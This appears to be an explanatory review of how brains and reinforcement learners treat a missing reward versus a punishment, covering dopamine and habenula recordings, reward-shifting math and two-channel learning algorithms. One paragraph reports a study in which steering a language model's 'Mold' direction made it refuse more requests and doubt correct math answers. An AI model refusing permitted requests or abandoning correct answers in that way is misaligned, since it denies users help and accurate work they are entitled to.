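*The control of tonic pain by active relief learning* describes a task that separates the surprise of relief from the offset of pain. Nineteen people in continuous pain pressed one of two buttons for a chance of four seconds of cooling. After one cue, the better button worked 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. If relief counts as 1, then for someone who has learned these odds, the prediction error when relief comes is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 with the better button and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 with the worse one. The pain stops just as completely in both cases. A brain area that responds four times as strongly to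 the less likely relief is tracking the surprise, while one that responds equally to both could be tracking the offset itself.

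## Brain signals for missing juice and for an air puff

Brain scans can't show individual neurons, so researchers have to record from neurons one at a time to learn whether the same ones respond to a missing reward and to a punisher.

### A pause when the juice doesn't come

Researchers usually lower a fine electrode into an animal's brain until it picks up the brief electrical pulses, or spikes, of a single neuron. They then compare the neuron's firing rate just before and just after an event. Many of these recordings come from midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine. In monkeys, researchers have usually identified these neurons by their location, spike shape and firing pattern. In mice, they can make dopamine neurons sensitive to light, then check whether a flash makes the recorded neuron fire.

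*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* (Matsumoto, Tian and colleagues, 2016) describes findings in monkeys by Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues. An unexpected reward made dopamine neurons fire a burst of spikes. Once a cue reliably came before the reward, the neurons fired a burst at the cue instead and responded less to the reward. If the reward then didn't arrive, the neurons paused their firing when it was due.

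These responses look like the prediction error of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a burst for a positive error and a pause for a negative one. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague set out this interpretation in 1997. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues (2020), in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine*, point out that the timing is more complicated, because a late reward causes a pause at the usual time and then a burst, while an early reward causes only a burst. The brain must therefore keep track of when the reward is due and whether it has already come, which it doesn't need to do to detect a shock.

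If dopamine neurons signaled all good and bad outcomes on one scale, a punisher should make them pause too. But a pause is a poor measure of how bad an event is. Suppose a neuron normally fires five times a second. If it falls silent for 0.3 seconds, it loses one or two spikes, and a much worse event could not make it lose more in that time.

The lateral habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, is a better place for the comparison because its neurons fire more when an outcome is bad. Matsumoto and Hikosaka recorded from 49 habenula neurons and 62 dopamine neurons in two monkeys (*Lateral habenula as a source of negative reward signals in dopamine neurons*, 2007). The monkeys had to look at a target that appeared on the left or right. For 24 trials, they got a drink only for looking to one side, and then the rewarded side switched without warning.

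A target on the unrewarded side made many habenula neurons fire more and dopamine neurons fire less. A target on the rewarded side had the opposite effects. When an expected drink did not come on the first trial after a switch, the habenula neurons again fired more and the dopamine neurons less.

The habenula probably helps cause the dopamine pause. On unrewarded trials, its neurons responded before the dopamine neurons did. A weak electrical pulse to the habenula also inhibited 18 of 22 dopamine neurons, while pulses to nearby tissue had no effect on the eight neurons tested. On rewarded trials the dopamine neurons responded first, so the habenula can't be starting their bursts. Matsumoto and Hikosaka saw a parallel with theories of opposed appetitive and aversive systems, but they had not yet given the monkeys anything aversive.

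### The same blue square in two settings

Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009) did so in their next habenula experiment, reported in *Representation of negative motivational value in the primate lateral habenula*. In one block of trials, two monkeys saw a picture that always came before juice, another that came before juice half the time, and a blue square that never did. In another block, a different picture always came before a puff of air to the face, another came before a puff half the time, and the same blue square meant no puff. The monkeys licked more in anticipation when juice was more likely and blinked more when a puff was more likely.

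Of 72 habenula neurons, 49 responded differently to different pictures. On average, these neurons fired most at the blue square in the juice block and at the picture that meant a puff was certain in the puff block. The two responses were equally strong, and neurons that responded strongly to one usually responded strongly to the other (correlation 0.906). The blue square caused no overall response in the puff block.

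Nothing followed the blue square in either block, so the difference must depend on what else the monkey could have expected. A simple calculation partly explains it. Suppose that juice is worth +1 and a puff −1, and that before each picture the monkey expects the average value of the three pictures in that block.

| Picture | Value | Average for the block | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain juice | +1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
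| Juice half the time | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| No juice (blue square) | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| No puff (blue square) | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Puff half the time | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Certain puff | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

By this calculation, the pictures for no juice and a certain puff are equally disappointing, which fits the neurons' responses. But it also implies that the blue square in the puff block is as good as the picture for certain juice. The juice picture inhibited habenula neurons, while the blue square had no net effect. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that the neurons represent unpleasant events more precisely than pleasant ones.

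The equal responses could mean that the monkeys found the two events equally bad. If a puff were worth −2, the difference for a guaranteed puff would be −1, twice the difference for no juice. But the neurons might instead adjust to the range of outcomes in each block, so that the worst picture always causes the same response. Missing juice would then match a mild puff in one experiment and a painful shock in another. The experiment did not vary the amount of juice or the strength of the puff, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

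The neurons' responses to the events overlapped much less than their responses to the pictures. Activity followed the prediction error for juice in 34 of the 72 neurons and the prediction error for the puff in 17. If these properties were unrelated, about 8 neurons should have had both (34 × 17 / 72). Ten did, which is not reliably different. The habenula as a whole therefore responded to both kinds of bad surprise, but often with different neurons.

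The puff and its warning also often affected different neurons. Thirteen neurons responded in the same direction to both, 18 responded only to the warning, and 20 responded only to an unexpected puff. Gray's claim that fear equals frustration concerns anticipation, so it fits these results better than a claim that losing a reward and receiving a punisher are the same event.

Other experiments suggest that activity in the habenula is unpleasant. *The Role of the Lateral Habenula in Punishment* cites studies in which stimulating the pathway from the habenula to the midbrain was aversive and could punish a response. According to *Learning shapes the aversion and reward responses of lateral habenula neurons*, destroying the habenula on both sides also impairs avoidance learning. Since missing juice activates the habenula, these results support the idea that omitting it can act as a punishment.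 But stimulation with an electrode or light may activate far more neurons at once than missing juice does.

The overlap may also be smaller further along the pathway. The habenula inhibits dopamine neurons partly through a relay called the rostromedial tegmental nucleus. *Timing and expectation of reward*, which presents a computer model of these connections, notes that aversive events activate most neurons in the relay, but that only some also respond to a missing reward.

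### Dopamine neurons that disagree about the puff

Dopamine neurons responded in a more complicated way to the same pictures, juice and puffs. *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals* (Matsumoto and Hikosaka, 2009) reports how many of 103 neurons recorded in two monkeys fired more or less than usual.

| Change in firing | Picture for a certain puff | Unexpected puff |
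|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 24 | 47 |
| Increase | 38 | 11 |
| No clear change | 41 | 45 |

The neurons that fired less at the picture for a guaranteed puff fit the idea of a single scale. They fired most at the picture for guaranteed juice, less than usual at the picture for no juice, and least at the picture for a guaranteed puff. The neurons that fired more at the puff picture also fired more at the picture for guaranteed juice, so they can't have been signaling how good or bad the outcome would be. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that they may signal how important a picture is. These neurons' response to a picture correlated with how quickly the monkeys looked at it, but only after the picture had been followed by juice or a puff.

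Dopamine neurons inhibited by an unexpected air puff also tended to fire less when expected juice was missing, as a prediction error would require. Neurons excited by the puff did not respond to missing juice. An animal could therefore have one dopamine signal that changes in the same way for both events and another that differs between them.

The neurons that the puff picture excited mostly lay higher and farther to the side in the midbrain than those it inhibited. Their location matters because dopamine neurons in different places send signals to different parts of the brain. Matsumoto and Tian's team cite later work in mice in which an electric shock activated dopamine neurons that connect to the outer part of the dorsal striatum but inhibited those that connect to its inner part. *The Aversion Function of the Limbic Dopaminergic Neurons* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) also cites evidence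 that aversive events raise dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its rear. This would give threats a separate dopamine signal, though that signal could still reflect how intense or important an event is rather than how unpleasant it is.

### Whether dopamine neurons ignore punishment

Christopher Fiorillo argued in 2013 that dopamine neurons do not signal aversiveness. According to Matsumoto and colleagues' summary of his evidence from monkeys, the neurons responded to an air puff just as they did to a neutral event. They responded less to a reward when it was predicted, but prediction did not change their response to a puff. Adding something aversive to a reward also did not reduce their response to it.

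Fiorillo concluded that the brain represents reward and aversiveness on two separate dimensions. If he was right, missing juice would make these neurons pause because it reduces the amount of reward. An air puff is also bad for the monkey, but it would not cause a pause, because it leaves the amount of reward unchanged. The original Rescorla-Wagner model likewise has separate scales for food and shock.

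The 2016 experiment in mice was partly a test of Fiorillo's conclusion. Its lead author, Hideyuki Matsumoto, is not the Matsumoto who recorded from monkeys with Hikosaka. His team used light to identify 72 dopamine neurons in 14 mice. This avoided a problem with many earlier recordings, because some supposed dopamine neurons excited by aversive events had turned out to be another kind of neuron.

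In one task, the mice smelled four odors. One was followed by water on 25 percent of trials, another by an air puff on 75 percent, and a third by nothing. The fourth was followed by water on 25 percent of trials and a puff on the other 75 percent. Fiorillo had delivered a reward and a puff together, and the two might have interfered with each other. With the fourth odor, the mice could expect both outcomes but never received them at once.

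On average, the 26 neurons in this task fired most to the water odor, less to the odor that predicted nothing and least to the puff odor. Their response to the combined odor fell between those to the water and puff odors, so expecting a puff apparently reduced the value of the expected water. A puff also inhibited dopamine neurons less when an odor had predicted it. These findings contradict Fiorillo's claims that the neurons don't combine good and bad outcomes and that prediction doesn't affect their response to punishment.

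The researchers then varied how often water followed the water odor. Some mice got water on 20 percent of trials and others on 90 percent, while the puffs stayed the same. The puff odor inhibited all 12 neurons in the mice that rarely got water, but only 11 of 17 in the mice that often did. When water was common, even an odor that predicted nothing caused a brief early burst of firing, perhaps because the neurons started to respond before the mouse had identified the odor. A similar burst after the puff odor could hide the inhibition that followed.

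This explains how careful experiments could reach opposite conclusions. But it doesn't show that the neurons Fiorillo recorded in monkeys would have signaled aversiveness if the monkeys had received fewer rewards, because the finding comes from mice. It also doesn't rule out neurons that are excited by punishment, because the mouse recordings came from one part of the midbrain, and the monkey neurons excited by the picture that predicted a puff were mostly in another.

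The evidence for a single scale is also incomplete. Among 37 neurons, the size of the response to unexpected water was unrelated to the size of the response to an unexpected puff (correlation −0.04). Matsumoto and colleagues infer that different mechanisms may produce the two responses. A neuron could therefore combine information about good and bad outcomes that reaches it separately.

In the settings with little water, the mice had little reason to expect any, so missing it would have been only a small disappointment. These results are therefore better evidence of how dopamine neurons respond to punishment than of whether they respond the same way to omission.

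### Missing water and a puff in the same mice

Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) compared omission with a puff more directly in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in four brain regions of seven mice. The sensor records the combined release from many neurons, so it can't show whether the same neurons responded to both events.

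The mice first learned that a tone came before water. The researchers then sometimes left out the water, replaced it with an air puff or gave a puff without the tone. The mice licked much less at the next tone whether the researchers had left out the water or replaced it with a puff, so the two events had similar effects by this measure.

Omitting the expected water lowered dopamine in two parts of the striatum, as the earlier recordings would suggest, but raised it in the medial prefrontal cortex and the basolateral amygdala. The air puff raised dopamine in all four regions. Across all sessions, dopamine fell below its usual level after both events in only 4 of 50 recordings.

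A puff makes a noise and touches the skin, while missing water gives the mouse no new sensation. Bouchard and colleagues therefore modeled the dopamine response as a weighted sum of a stimulus's physical intensity and the prediction error. In this model, a region can respond in opposite directions to two equally bad surprises. For example, if the weights are 2 for intensity and 1 for error, missing water with an error of −1 and an intensity of 0 produces a response of −1, while a puff with the same error and an intensity of 1 produces −1 + 2 = +1.

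In the striatum, a puff raised dopamine less when it replaced expected water than when it came without the tone. This would be expected if the missing water lowered dopamine while the puff raised it. But the model assumes that a puff has a negative prediction error, so it can show how the puff's physical impact could hide a negative signal but can't show that the signal exists. It also doesn't easily explain why missing water raised dopamine in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala even though nothing new had touched the mouse.

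The strength of the puff might also matter. Bouchard's team used air at 50 pounds per square inch, compared with 20 to 30 in the monkey habenula experiment, although the effect on the face also depends on the distance and the size of the tube. *Mesolimbic dopamine release precedes actively sought aversive stimuli in mice* reports that, in eight mice, a puff briefly raised dopamine in part of the striatum and then lowered it. The researchers attribute the rise to the puff's physical impact and the fall to its unpleasantness.

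Those mice also poked their noses into an opening to receive air puffs. If an animal works for a puff, the puff is not a punisher for it by Solomon's definition, at least at that moment. Experimenters who use a puff to represent punishment should therefore check that the animal would work to avoid it. The monkeys blinked to protect their eyes when they expected a puff, but this does not show how hard they would have worked to prevent it.

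### Separate pathways to the same pause

Mollick and colleagues built their model partly because a simple prediction error doesn't distinguish reward from punishment in a principled way. Their model separates learning about cues from learning to expect the outcome. The part representing the amygdala learns to produce a dopamine burst at a food cue. The part representing the ventral striatum learns when to expect the food. It cancels the burst that the food would otherwise cause on arrival, and if the food doesn't arrive, it causes a pause in dopamine firing through the lateral habenula.

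Each part contains two competing pathways, one for evidence that a particular outcome will happen and one for evidence that it won't. When food stops coming, the model strengthens the pathway against food instead of erasing the earlier learning. This helps explain why an extinguished response can return. The model has another set of pathways for aversive events, which largely mirror those for reward but differ in important ways.

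Missing food would therefore count as evidence against food, and a shock as evidence for shock. The two could lead to a dopamine pause through different steps. This would explain how the responses to water and air puffs could be unrelated in size even though both affected the same neurons.

The model also helps explain why cues for no food do not extinguish when they appear alone, although the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that they should. The rule implies a positive error in that case, but Mollick and colleagues cite recordings in which dopamine neurons did not signal one. Both results are easier to explain if the brain stores evidence against food separately from evidence for it than if it gives each cue a single number.

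The model is useful here mainly because it shows that a common dopamine signal doesn't require a common system for reward and punishment. Its success is not independent proof that the brain has separate aversive pathways, because Mollick and colleagues designed it to account for many results that a simpler rule could not, and a model with more parts can usually fit more results.

This arrangement could also explain why cues for no food block learning about shock but do not increase avoidance the way a shock cue does. Matsumoto and Hikosaka suggest that the habenula may contribute to this blocking. If so, a no-food cue could reduce learning about shock because both activate the habenula, while separate threat pathways would be needed to make a rat run to safety. However, their monkeys learned about juice and puffs in separate sets of trials, so the experiment did not test whether habenula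 activity causes the blocking.

### Why the same brain region may not mean the same state

Besides its role in fear, the amygdala contributes to the reaction to a smaller reward. Green and colleagues report that temporarily inactivating its central part or damaging its basolateral part disrupts the drop in drinking when rats receive weaker sugar water. Infusing diazepam into the amygdala eliminates the drop. These experiments show that the amygdala helps produce the reaction, which recordings alone can't show. But according to Matsumoto and Hikosaka's review of earlier recordings, some neurons in the amygdala carry information about reward and others about punishment. Damage to the region could therefore affect reactions to reward and punishment even if no single neuron responds to both.

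Human brain scans have the same limitation. Green and colleagues summarize recent meta-analyses, which combine the results of many scanning studies. Omitting a reward increased activity in the anterior insula, nearby frontal cortex and parts of the cingulate cortex. It decreased activity in the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and a region toward the back of the brain.

Activity in the insula and cingulate is weak evidence that an event was unpleasant, and even weaker evidence that it felt like a punisher. Both regions often respond to pain as well as to missing rewards, which might suggest that people experience a missing reward as something like pain. But the cingulate also responds to mistakes and to conflicts between possible answers. In the experiment on relief from continuous pain, activity in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate changed both when the outcome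 was better than expected and when it was worse.

The scans are harder still to interpret when trials without a reward serve as the baseline. Suppose a region's activity is 3 after a reward and 1 after no reward. The reward might have raised it from 1 to 3, or its omission might have lowered it from 3 to 1. To tell which happened, researchers need trials on which people had no reason to expect a reward. They also need trials with a punisher to compare omission with punishment.

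The habenula result is especially hard to check in people because the human habenula is tiny relative to the resolution of an ordinary scan. Green and colleagues cite studies in which it responded when people did not get orange juice they expected. *The Neural Correlates of Cued Reward Omission* tested a cue that meant a reward would not come. The habenula seemed to respond more to this cue than to the average of the control cues, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Other studies have found habenula activity in response to warnings of shock, so the evidence in people is better for a response to a threatened shock than to a cue for no reward.

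Even a brain signal that reliably follows a loss may not measure how bad the loss feels. In a computer task that Green and colleagues describe, people sometimes lost money after answering correctly. Researchers measured a rhythm of four to eight cycles a second over the middle of the frontal cortex. This rhythm usually strengthens when an outcome is worse than expected. A stronger rhythm after a loss went with faster responses on the next trial, but the people who reported the most frustration tended to have a weaker rhythm.

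## Missing reward and penalty in an artificial learner

Computer scientists have built learning programs that use the same kind of error that appears in dopamine recordings. Mollick and colleagues explain that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning from the Rescorla-Wagner rule, and that neuroscientists later used it to account for dopamine bursts and pauses. In such a program, a missing reward and a penalty can have exactly the same effect, but researchers cannot arrange this for a rat.

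### The temporal-difference error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a square in a maze. It takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Programmers usually call a negative reward a penalty or punishment.

The agent tries to collect the largest total over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 when it comes one step later and 0.81 when it comes two steps later. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted total that the agent expects from that state onward. After each step, the agent computes the temporal-difference error:

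δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, s is the state the agent has left and s′ is the state it has reached. The first two terms are a new estimate of the value of s, and the last term is the previous estimate. The agent then moves the previous estimate part of the way toward the new one. Because the error includes expected future reward, a cue can gain value by leading to another cue for food, before any food arrives.

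If the task ends after the next step, V(s′) is 0 and the error is the reward minus the expectation, as it was for the two rats when food and shock were on a single scale. The error is −1 whether the agent expects 1 and receives 0 or expects 0 and receives −1, so its estimate falls by the same amount in both cases. Many agents also use the error to adjust how often they repeat an action, and that adjustment would be the same too.

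Whether the two errors match depends on the value of the next state, V(s′). If the penalty comes from falling into a pit that takes ten steps to climb out of, V(s′) is probably lower after the fall than after finding an empty cup, so the fall produces a larger error. The two cases also diverge with repetition, as they did for the rats, so only the individual updates are equivalent.

### Adding the same number to every reward

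Whether a reward is positive or negative may not matter. If a task never ends and the programmer adds a constant c to every reward, the value of every action rises by c for the current step, γc for the next, γ²c for the one after that, and so on, for a total of c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, every value rises by 10, so the best action is still the best.

*Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves this in a slightly different form, by adding (1 − γ)c to each reward and showing that every value rises by c. Once the values have shifted, the errors are the same as before:

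(r + 1) + 0.9(V(s′) + 10) − (V(s) + 10) = r + 0.9V(s′) − V(s)

A programmer who gives an agent 1 for food, 0 for an empty cup and −1 for a shock could give it 2, 1 and 0 instead. The agent would never receive a negative number, but its best behavior would be the same. The shock would still be 1 worse than the empty cup, so the two would not be equivalent. Because the zero point can be moved this way, the numbers measure only how much better or worse one outcome is than another, not whether either is good or bad in itself.

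The zero point does matter if the agent can end the task. Suppose it can end the task at any time by leaving a room. It gets a reward of 1 for leaving and 0 for each step it waits. The table gives the total value of three plans with γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Original rewards | 1 added to every reward | 1 added, and still paid after the task ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave now | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Wait one step, then leave | 0.9 | 2.8 | 10.9 |
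| Never leave | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With the original rewards, the agent should leave at once, but after the constant is added it should never leave, because leaving would end the extra reward. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a constant shift can change the best behavior in this way.

One remedy, shown in the last column, is to continue the payments after the task ends, so that all three plans gain 10. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general condition that whatever the change adds at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. For example, a constant adds the same amount to every plan if every episode has the same number of steps.

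When an agent can end its task, it receives zero reward after the task ends. It therefore has a reason to leave if it loses 1 on every step, and a reason to stay if it gains 1. This comparison with zero is close to Solomon's definition of punishment, in which the animal prefers no stimulus to the punisher. There is no such comparison in a task that never ends, because the agent can only exchange one reward value for another.

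A shift can also affect how quickly an agent learns. Agents often start with every estimate at 0. If the programmer subtracts 1 from each reward, the estimates for actions the agent has tried soon become negative. Untried actions then look better, so the agent explores more. Adding 1 has the opposite effect. In a simple goal-reaching task, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) found that a negative shift sped up learning more than a conventional method that encourages agents to visit unfamiliar states.

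This effect comes from the gap between the rewards and the initial estimates. If the programmer shifts those estimates by the same amount as the true values, an agent that chooses by comparing actions will learn as it did before. Negative rewards alone therefore do not encourage exploration.

### Training language models by comparison

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. In a widely used method called group-relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores them. The developers then make each answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which is its score minus the group's average.

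Suppose two of four answers are right. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.5. If right answers score 0 and wrong ones −1, the average is −0.5.

| Scores | Average | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 0, 0, −1, −1 | −0.5 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

The model receives the same training whether the developers penalize wrong answers or only withhold a reward for them. The original version of the method also divides by the group's standard deviation, but that is 0.5 in both cases, so the advantages still match.

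Subtracting the average makes a missing reward and a penalty equivalent. In a simpler method that uses the raw score, a score of 0 would leave an answer's probability unchanged, while −1 would lower it. Adding a constant to the raw scores does not change the average direction of learning over many samples, but it adds noise, which is one reason to subtract an average.

The equivalence also holds only if all the scores change together. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and −1, their average is 0.25 and their advantages are 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. The model learns to avoid the wrong answer more strongly than "I don't know". If all four answers score −1, every advantage is 0, so the penalties have no effect.

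In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used a version of this method that Zichen Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained language models to move through a text-based maze with three kinds of tile, which the models saw only as emoji. The reward was 20 for stepping on "Gold", −10 for "Mold" and −0.1 for "Path". Every run lasted 15 steps, so adding 10 to each tile's reward would have raised every total by 150 and left the advantages unchanged. The researchers could therefore have run the same training without any negative rewards.

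They then measured the models' internal activity just as the models chose a move onto Gold or Mold. For each kind of tile, they found the direction in which this activity differed from the activity for the other tiles. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is −1 for exact opposites and 0 for unrelated directions. The lowest similarity in each model was between −0.13 and −0.23 before training and between −0.84 and −0.95 afterwards. The models seem to have learned to represent Gold and Mold as opposites, although they could have learned a separate detector for each.

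Artificially strengthening the Mold direction also affected the models outside the maze. They wrote more negatively, refused more requests and doubted correct answers to math problems. This suggests that reward and penalty had become linked to a more general representation of things going well or badly.

However, the experiment did not compare a penalty with a missing reward. A random "wind" sometimes overrode the models' moves, so a model must sometimes have headed for Gold and landed on Path. Researchers could compare its activity after missing Gold in this way with its activity after an unexpected step onto Mold.

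It is also unclear how much of the result is due to punishment. Han and colleagues found largely the same effects in models that received no rewards or penalties and had only imitated good routes, which avoided Mold tiles.

### Does one number mean no distinction?

One could argue from this evidence that artificial learners, unlike animals, cannot distinguish between losing a reward and being harmed. Animals process harm partly through a separate channel, while these learners receive a single number for both good and bad outcomes.

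*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) contrasts the single reward of standard reinforcement learning with the separate but interacting reward and punishment pathways of animals. Mollick and colleagues argue more directly that a simple prediction error does not distinguish reward from punishment in a principled way.

Some dopamine neurons and other brain pathways respond to threats but not to missing rewards, which gives the premise about animals some support. But neuroscientists have not settled how the brain represents pleasant and unpleasant states. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that these states could lie on one dimension with a zero point or on two separate dimensions.

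A separate channel for harm is also not enough for the argument, because an animal would still treat loss as harm if missing food fully activated that channel. The blocking and avoidance experiments with rats suggest that loss and harm partly overlap. A learner that treated the two as either identical or unrelated would therefore differ from a rat.

The premise about artificial learners is true of the reward, but an agent can still use its other inputs to distinguish loss from harm. A robot with a camera can see the difference between an empty cup and a pit. After the same error of −1, it might learn to look in another cup or to back away from the pit's edge, because the error changes its estimates for different states and actions in each case.

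In some systems, it is even misleading to say that the learner receives the number. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in common forms of training, a neural network produces its output before the reward arrives. The training program then uses the reward to change the network's connections. Because the reward doesn't affect how the network processed that input, the network can't react to a penalty at the time the way a rat reacts to a shock.

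Other networks take rewards as input. Butlin's example is algorithm distillation, in which a network can relate past rewards to its earlier observations and actions, and this affects what it does next. Such a network receives 0 and −1 as different inputs, so adding 1 to all of its rewards might change its behavior, even in an unending task, if it has learned to respond differently to particular numbers.

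The conclusion therefore does not follow for every artificial learner. But one common type of learner does confuse the two events.

### Mistaking no reward for punishment

In *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation*, Connor and Trappenberg (2013) considered agents that estimate a state's value from its features. Suppose feature A is followed by a reward of 1, while A and X together are followed by nothing. The simplest solution gives A a value of 1 and X a value of −1. If X later appears alone, the agent predicts a punishment of −1, although nothing bad has ever followed X.

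Connor and Trappenberg treat this as a mistake. They worry that such an agent could show "fear-related responses instead of disappointment-related responses." To avoid this, they use one predictor for reward and another for punishment, and replace any negative prediction with 0. The agent then subtracts the predicted punishment from the predicted reward. X can still cancel the reward predicted by A, but by itself it predicts 0 reward and 0 punishment, so its value is 0.

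They tested both designs on simulated data with four features, two that predicted reward or punishment and two that canceled those predictions. Each training set had 50 examples. The single-value learners made large errors when a canceling feature was stronger than the one it canceled, unless they had seen many such examples. The learners with separate predictors did much better with little experience, and one made almost no errors regardless of how many such examples it had seen.

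The test favored the separate predictors because Connor and Trappenberg calculated the correct values the way those predictors do, by removing negative predictions and subtracting. The single-value learners also improved with more examples, so the confusion isn't inevitable. An agent that learned a separate value for every combination of features would infer nothing about X alone from A and X together.

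The value of −1 treated as a mistake here may partly reflect how rats learn, since it would explain why a no-food cue can block learning about shock. With Connor and Trappenberg's separate predictors, X predicts no punishment, so it should block no more than a neutral cue does. Goodman and Fowler's results with rats do not fit this prediction.

The separate predictors do better on extinction. When X appears alone and nothing follows, the reward predictor already gives 0, so there is almost nothing to correct. X therefore keeps its ability to cancel a reward, as Zimmer-Hart and Rescorla found with real inhibitors. In a single-value learner, X would lose that ability, though that design explains a result that the separate predictors get wrong.

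### A separate term for disappointment

In 1982, Daly and Daly combined the Rescorla-Wagner rule with Amsel's theory in a model that represents reward and loss separately, without using shock. They applied it to more than 30 learning situations, according to *A brief history of frustrative nonreward research*. In the model, getting less reward than expected weakens the expectation of reward and also builds a separate tendency to avoid the situation. Later rewards can counteract this tendency.

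A simplified version of Daly and Daly's equations shows how they could explain rats' reaction to weaker sugar water. As in the earlier example, the rat's expectation starts at 1 and moves halfway toward 0.4 after each session with the weak solution. Its anticipatory frustration moves halfway toward the disappointment in that session, which is the expectation minus 0.4. The rat's tendency to drink is its expectation minus its anticipatory frustration. The table gives the values at the start of each session.

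| Session with weak solution | Expectation | Anticipatory frustration | Tendency to drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

A rat that has always had the weak solution stays at 0.4. The switched rat falls below this level and then recovers. The simplified model reacts too slowly, since real rats already drink less during the first session, but it shows why a separate term helps. Such a learner can also show frustration without any way to represent pain.

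Stephen Grossberg's gated dipole, a model circuit from the 1970s, instead links loss and harm through the same channel. The circuit has one channel for good events and one for bad events, and the channel with the stronger output suppresses the other. Both receive a steady background signal, which passes through a store of chemical transmitter that runs down with use and refills slowly.

For example, suppose the background signal is 1 and a food cue adds 1 to the good channel. A channel's output is its signal multiplied by its remaining transmitter, and the transmitter settles at 1/(1 + signal).

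| Moment | Good channel's output | Bad channel's output |
|---|---|---|
| During the food cue | 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 | 1 × 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Just after the cue ends | 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 | 1 × 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Arousal raises the background to 3 during the cue | 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.50 |

When the cue ends, the good channel's transmitter has not yet recovered, so the bad channel is briefly stronger. Grossberg proposed that an unexpected omission also causes a burst of arousal in both channels. As the last row shows, this burst can make the bad channel stronger even while the food cue is present. If a shock has been activating the bad channel, the same process produces relief when the shock stops. In this model, missing food can act like a punisher even though the good and bad channels are separate.

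### A separate channel for penalties

In 2013, Robert Lowe and Tom Ziemke explored learning from reward and from punishment separately. Wang and Uchibe describe early models of this kind as having two learning systems, one for positive and one for negative rewards, each with its own way of estimating value and choosing actions.

Stefan Elfwing and Ben Seymour introduced the MaxPain algorithm in 2017. Wang and Uchibe explain that it estimates future reward by assuming that the agent will take the most rewarding actions, and future pain by assuming that it will take the most painful ones. Suppose that stepping into a pit gives a reward of −1. A standard agent that can easily avoid the pit might give the neighboring square a value of 0. In MaxPain, that square has a pain value of −1, because the worst action there is to step into the pit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next square away from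 the pit has a pain value of −0.9 and the one after that −0.81, which gives the agent a reason to keep its distance.

Wang and Uchibe's algorithm, a successor to MaxPain, splits an ordinary reward R into a positive part, max(R, 0), and a negative part, min(R, 0). The table shows the errors if each channel simply compares what it receives with what it expects.

| Event | Error with one number | Reward channel's error | Punishment channel's error |
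|---|---|---|---|
| An expected reward of 1 is missing | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| An unexpected penalty of 1 arrives | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| An unexpected reward of 1 arrives | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| An expected penalty of 1 is missing | +1 | 0 | +1 |

This agent is a direct counterexample to the argument because it receives one number but treats a missing reward and a penalty differently. Unlike a standard agent, it can also behave differently if the programmer adds a constant to every reward. Adding 1, for example, turns a penalty of −1 into 0, so the penalty no longer enters the punishment channel.

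But splitting R into two channels cannot recover information lost when reward and punishment are combined into a single number. If food worth 1 and a shock worth −1 arrive together, R is 0 and neither channel receives anything. Connor and Trappenberg's agent avoids this problem because it detects reward and punishment separately before combining its predictions.

The split also makes missing rewards less like punishment than they seem to be in rats, because losing an expected reward has no effect on the punishment channel in the table. To become frustrated, an agent of this kind would need something like Daly and Daly's term or a connection between its channels.

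Wang and Uchibe tested their algorithm on a simulated robot in three mazes, with a reward of 5 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.5 for each collision. A standard agent called DQN took the longest routes and had the most collisions. An earlier two-channel algorithm quickly learned to avoid collisions but was less consistent in the most complex maze. The new algorithm, whose two channels influence each other during training, learned slightly more slowly at first but was more consistent.

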